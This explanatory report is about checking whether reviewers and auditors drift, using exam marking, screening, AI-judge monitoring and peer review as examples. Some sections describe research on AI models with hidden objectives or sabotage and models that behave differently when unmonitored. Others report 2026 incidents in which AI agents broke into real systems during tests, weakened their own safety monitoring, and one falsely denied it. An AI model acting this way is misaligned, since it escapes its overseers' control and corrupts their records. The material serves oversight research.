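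Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, counted how far examiners' marks were from the definitive ones in physics. Their counts give these shares and averages:

| Year | Seeded answers marked | Too severe | Exact | Too lenient | Average difference in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.33 million | 2.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% | −0.007 |
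| 2014 | 1.87 million | 3.2% | 93.9% | 2.9% | −0.005 |
| 2015 | 2.19 million | 2.7% | 94.7% | 2.6% | −0.002 |

Examiners became more lenient by about 0.005 marks per question over two years, which is far too little to matter. Few reviewing bodies could show so precisely that their reviewers' standard had stayed steady relative to a reference.

Physics is an easy case because most questions have clear answers and carry few marks. In Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's update to *Marking consistency metrics*, which uses 2017 data, the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade ranges from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. Several marks can be legitimate for the same essay, but the boards record only one as definitive. Rhead and colleagues think that mark may also be wrong when most examiners choose a different one.

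They also warn that a board could make its marking look better by seeding only answers that are easy to mark. Ofqual has been wary of publishing the figures for a related reason. In *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, it repeats its earlier view that publishing them might compromise the monitoring of live marking.

### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose that a reviewing body's detection rate falls from 90% to 80% between two periods. To have an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many seeded bad cases in each period:

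*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The body needs about 200 seeded bad cases. With 50, its chance of noticing a change in reviewers' performance would be about 29%. It also needs seeded good cases, or it could mistake reviewers who have become stricter for reviewers who have become better at telling good cases from bad.

If seeded bad cases make up 5% of the workload, the reviewing body has to handle 4,000 cases per period. A team of 20 developers who each answer 200 permission prompts a month reaches that number in a month, so it could use seeded cases as long as approving a planted command does no damage, as in Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands. A hospital panel that rules on two agents a year handles far too few cases.

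Ranking individual reviewers takes many more seeds than checking a whole group. At the airport, each screener had to see 93 planted images in the first half-year for scores to reach 70% reliability, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year this number had risen to 189, because so many screeners were close to a perfect score. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 80% when a score can affect someone's job. Reaching that level took 324 images per screener in the last half-year.

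### Hiding flaws in AI models

Researchers test the people and programs that audit AI models by giving them models with known flaws. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly seek the approval of the automated judges used in AI training. They asked four teams, who knew only that something might be wrong, to investigate it. Three teams found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

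Later studies use more models and use AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours (such as flattery or a secret political loyalty), two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the models not to confess. An auditing agent that could only chat with a model identified the flaw in 35.5% of attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%.

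The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the flaw. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of attempts when the model had learned its flaw from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour. Nobody knows which of these a naturally occurring flaw would resemble, so neither result can serve as the detection rate for real audits. An attempt also counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, but an auditor who reported ten suspected flaws in every model, nine of them false, would be hard to use.

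In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The three models weren't trained to conceal their sabotage, so any serious audit should do at least this well.

Ordinary tests can miss concealed flaws. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard methods for provoking hidden behaviour produced the misbehaviour about as often in five clean models as in the flawed ones. They then trained each model on blatant examples of the misbehaviour while letting only a small part of the model change. The flawed models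 picked it up faster, much as a lapsed pianist relearns a piece faster than a beginner learns it. The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted, one model's habit of claiming to have run code when it hadn't, but the auditor still has to guess which behaviour to test for.

Auditors may soon have to check AI models' research as well as the models themselves. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors detect sabotaged research. A human expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five people performed 104 audits, with 90 minutes, AI assistance and the full record of the work for each. They gave a sabotaged experiment a higher suspicion score than an honest one only 59% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. They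 fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. The best AI auditors probably did somewhat better than people, though still not well.

In one experiment, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw, but none noticed the other two. The auditors also often suspected honest work, so their warnings would be almost useless if sabotage were rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of experiments were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of alarms would concern a sabotaged one. All the sabotage came from one person, so other saboteurs might be easier or harder to catch.

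Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls evaluation awareness. To make its tests more realistic, AISI has built a tool that imitates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company. Evaluation awareness can produce a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 40% of tests, its measured rate is 3%. If a later version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 1% and the model looks safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

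### References that stay fixed, and references that go stale

Pre-marked exam answers keep examiners consistent with senior examiners, but not with last year's standard, because the seniors choose and mark new answers every year. If all the senior examiners became more lenient, the others would follow. The differences between their marks would stay close to zero, so the physics figures wouldn't show the change.

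England has a separate check on grades for GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. Exam boards rely heavily on precedent when they set these grades, aiming to give similar grades to year groups that had similar results at primary school. This keeps grades stable but can hide a real change in what pupils know. Since 2017, Ofqual has therefore had a sample of pupils sit the National Reference Test in English and maths shortly before their GCSEs. Most questions stay the same each year, and Ofqual keeps them secret. If pupils do better on the same questions, the boards have a reason independent of their own past decisions to award more high grades.

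The test requires hundreds of schools to give up teaching time, and it covers only two subjects. Pupils' grades don't depend on it, so a change in how hard they try could be mistaken for a change in what they know. The questions could also become outdated as teaching changes.

*Who Drifted* applies the same idea to automated judges. A company might use an AI judge to score its chatbot's answers every day. If the scores fall, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has become harsher, perhaps because its supplier updated it without notice. To tell which, the study uses a set of old answers with fixed human scores, and the judge regularly rescores one of them while scoring new answers. A decline in the chatbot can't affect the old answers, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed. The frozen-rater study of peer review did the reverse,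 keeping the judge fixed while the papers changed.

The company also needs to check for changes continually without raising false alarms. The common approach of running an ordinary significance test after every new answer makes a false alarm more likely with each test. In simulations where nothing had changed, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

The study instead treats each check as a bet. Let *g* be a rescaled gap between the judge's score and the human score, and *g*₀ its average when monitoring began. A bet that the judge has become harsher starts with a stake of 1, and after each old answer the stake becomes

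new stake = old stake × [1 + *λ*(*g*₀ − *g*)]

Here *λ* is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the bet is fair, and a fair bet has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever growing a stake of 1 to 100. The study used ten such bets, one in each direction for each of five qualities such as helpfulness, and raised an alarm when any stake reached 100. The chance of a false alarm was therefore at most 10%, however often anyone checked the stakes.

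The method attributes a change in scores to the judge if the alarm for the judge comes before the alarm for the chatbot or soon after it. In one test, the researchers replaced the judge with a newer model that gave higher scores. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on text summaries, and it missed the change in the other ten. This test was easy in one respect, because the monitor checked only for falling scores and a more generous judge couldn't make the product seem worse. In a harder test, the researchers told the judge to be stricter. With the longest waiting period they tried, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

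The main test used 200 old answers and rescored one of them for every five new answers. This cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything. A cheaper version, with 50 old answers and one rescoring for every 20 new ones, mistook 48 of 60 artificial changes to the judge for changes in the product. The method can also miss a decline in the product that coincides with a change in the judge, because it then attributes the difference only to the judge.

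The human scores can also become outdated. If people now want shorter answers than they did when they scored the old ones, a judge that has adjusted to this change will seem to have drifted. A company can have people rescore some of the old answers every year, but it should keep the original scores too. If it overwrites them, the reference will drift along with the people who score it.

### Learning what happened to approved and rejected cases

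Seeds and reference sets contain only what their designers thought of. Real outcomes can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but a reviewing body that waits for complaints will see a biased selection of outcomes. It can instead thoroughly investigate a random sample of approved cases. The hospital panel could have nurses examine 300 randomly chosen patient records a year for errors by AI agents, whether or not anyone had complained.

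Checking a sample of records works well for common errors but poorly for rare disasters. If an agent seriously harms one patient in 2,000, nurses would need to examine about 6,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding a case. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. They would learn more from counting smaller errors that could have led to serious harm, such as wrong doses that someone corrected in time.

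Rejected cases need a different approach, because they normally produce no outcomes. Where a mistake would do little harm and could be reversed, a reviewing body can approve a few of them at random as a trial. Suppose a panel rejects 60 agents, half of which are safe. If it tries 12 of them and finds six safe, it can estimate that between about 21% and 79% of the rejected agents were safe. Even the low end of that wide range would mean the panel is turning away many safe agents. A hospital could let rejected agents draft orders that nobody carries out and compare the drafts with what doctors ordered. Someone supervising a coding agent could run blocked commands on a disposable copy of the files.

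Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, explain why ordinary experience can't replace external checks. People come to rely on an AI system a little more with each satisfactory use, and severe failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. A serious accident may be the first sign that they rely on it too much.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 taught overseers

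A trial is safe only if it is isolated from the outside world. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

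These cases complicate efforts to make tests more realistic. Overseers worry that a model will recognise a test and behave well only there, but a model that has seen many realistic tests may also mistake a real system for a test and do things it would otherwise avoid. Testers therefore need to check that a test is isolated, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside it, instead of relying on what they told the model.

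The incidents also showed how slowly information can reach the people affected. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied it, so an overseer who relied on its account would have recorded no incident.

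The number of published cases can't show whether agents became more dangerous in 2026. Companies may have looked harder for incidents after the first disclosures, and a company that looks less carefully will report fewer.

### Who has to report an incident

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Deadlines in a voluntary code of practice include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for some other serious harms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Developers have 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death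 or serious injury.

These laws shorten the delay but leave gaps. Most of California's categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception covers a model that, outside a test of that behaviour, deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring, and it applies only if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably not qualify. But harmless incidents are far more common than disasters, and a panel that wants to check its standard before anyone dies has to learn from the harmless ones.

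The developer also decides, at least at first, whether an event meets the definition. As with hospitals' incident logs, staff who have come to see a kind of misbehaviour as normal may not report it. Regulators could compare reports with random samples of agents' activity logs to estimate how many events go unreported.

### Outside auditors and their shared blind spots

An outside auditor can examine what a developer has overlooked or prefers not to report. In September 2026, six AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the US president under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so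 the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

How much these auditors add will depend on how independent they are. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

- Who controls and pays the auditor?
- Does the auditor depend on the same AI models and tools as the system under audit?
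- Could the company or its AI have altered the evidence?

The lowest of the three grades becomes the grade for the whole audit. An outside firm paid by the company would get a 2 on the first question. If it relied on logs the company could edit, it would get a 1 on the third, and so a 1 overall. Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete. In an example that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, a monitoring service had to exclude 82 web addresses because it might have recorded only part of each page, in most cases after reaching a size limit. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered such a record, but not that the record covers the whole page.

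Adding more auditors of the same kind helps only up to a point. Suppose that 30% of flaws fall into a blind spot that all of them share, and that each auditor independently misses 30% of the rest. One auditor then misses 51% of all flaws, two miss 36%, and ten still miss 30%. If the second auditor also misses 51% of flaws but has unrelated blind spots, the pair misses only 26%, which is better than any number of similar auditors could do.

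These percentages are invented, and real auditors are never completely independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a classic software experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together much more often than they would have by chance, because some problems are hard for everyone.

Auditors can also lose their independence by learning from each other's rulings, as in an informational cascade. To slow this, each firm could record its conclusions before reading anyone else's. Regulators could also occasionally give every firm a deliberately flawed model to test whether the firms can find flaws rather than whether they agree.

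### Why a second panel can't supply the truth

A reviewing body that wants to check itself might ask a second panel of similar people to judge the same cases. Suppose that each panel's score for a case is the sum of its true quality *q*, a bias *b* that all such reviewers share, and a random error:

first panel's score = *q* + *b* + *e*₁

second panel's score = *q* + *b* + *e*₂

difference = *e*₁ − *e*₂

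Comparing the two NeurIPS committees' decisions on the same papers could measure noise but not shared drift, because the papers' quality and the bias the committees shared both cancel out in the comparison.

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a paper's true quality would be unobservable even if it existed, so they aim to predict the average opinion of all suitable reviewers. In their analysis of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a single reviewer raised about 6% of the distinct issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. They used past reviews to build a checklist of common criticisms, which an AI model fills in for each paper. In simulations with AI reviewers, the checklist cut the error of a three-reviewer committee by 58% for NeurIPS papers and 21% for ICLR papers.

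That reduction in noise is useful because it makes a paper's acceptance depend less on who reviews it. But "error" here means distance from the average reviewer's opinion. If reviewers generally overlook a certain kind of mistake, a checklist built from their past reviews will probably omit it too, and three reviewers who use it will agree more closely while still missing the mistake.

Some criticisms can be checked. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to compare reviewers' concrete claims with the final papers and found that the papers clearly refuted 18% of them. Some of those claims may have been true of the version the reviewers read. A conference could still learn more about its reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of such claims by hand than by convening another committee.

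### Proof, for what someone has specified

A reviewing body can check some properties of software exactly. In *formal verification*, someone specifies precisely what a program must do, and a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof that the program always does it. A small, well-tested program then checks every step of the proof. It applies the same rules to each proof, so earlier approvals don't influence the result.

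Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI has greatly reduced the work that proofs require. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found.

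A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that sorts patients by urgency, and the specification requires only that the list be in order of urgency. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The hospital would also have to specify that every patient appears on the list exactly once. Even then, the proof would not show whether the urgency scores are right.

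A hospital could prove that the software around an AI agent never lets the agent order more than the maximum dose in a table or send records outside the hospital, but it could not prove that an order is good for the patient, because nobody can write down exactly what that means. Standards can drift again if the panel accepts a slightly weaker specification each time because the last one caused no trouble. The protection will then shrink even though every proof is correct.

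### Choosing between the checks

The ratings below are rough and assume that someone runs each check competently.

| Anchor | Delay | Coverage | Independence from past rulings | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Minutes to weeks | Flaws that someone thought to plant | High, unless senior reviewers set the answers | Moderate, because reviewers or models may recognise them |
| Fixed reference set | Hours to a year | Cases like those in the set | High at first, but the set can go stale | Moderate, and easy if the set leaks |
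| Random follow-up | Weeks to years | Common problems in approved cases | High if checkers don't know the ruling | Low |
| Trial approvals | Weeks to years | Rejected cases that are safe to try | High if chance picks the cases | Low |
| Incident reports | Days to years | Harm that someone notices and reports | Depends on who decides what counts | High, because people can fail to report |
| Outside auditors | Weeks to months | Whatever they have access to | Depends on their funding, tools and evidence | Moderate |
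| Machine-checked proof | Seconds to check, but longer to write | Properties that someone specified | Very high | Low for the proof, high for the specification |

A reviewing body with few cases may have to apply these checks to the people whose reviews it relies on. The hospital panel makes too few rulings for seeding, but doctors sign thousands of AI-drafted notes. The panel could plant 200 faulty drafts among them each quarter and use software to keep the planted drafts out of patients' records. If doctors began to catch fewer of the faults, the panel would know it could no longer rely on "a doctor reads every draft" as a reason to approve the next agent.
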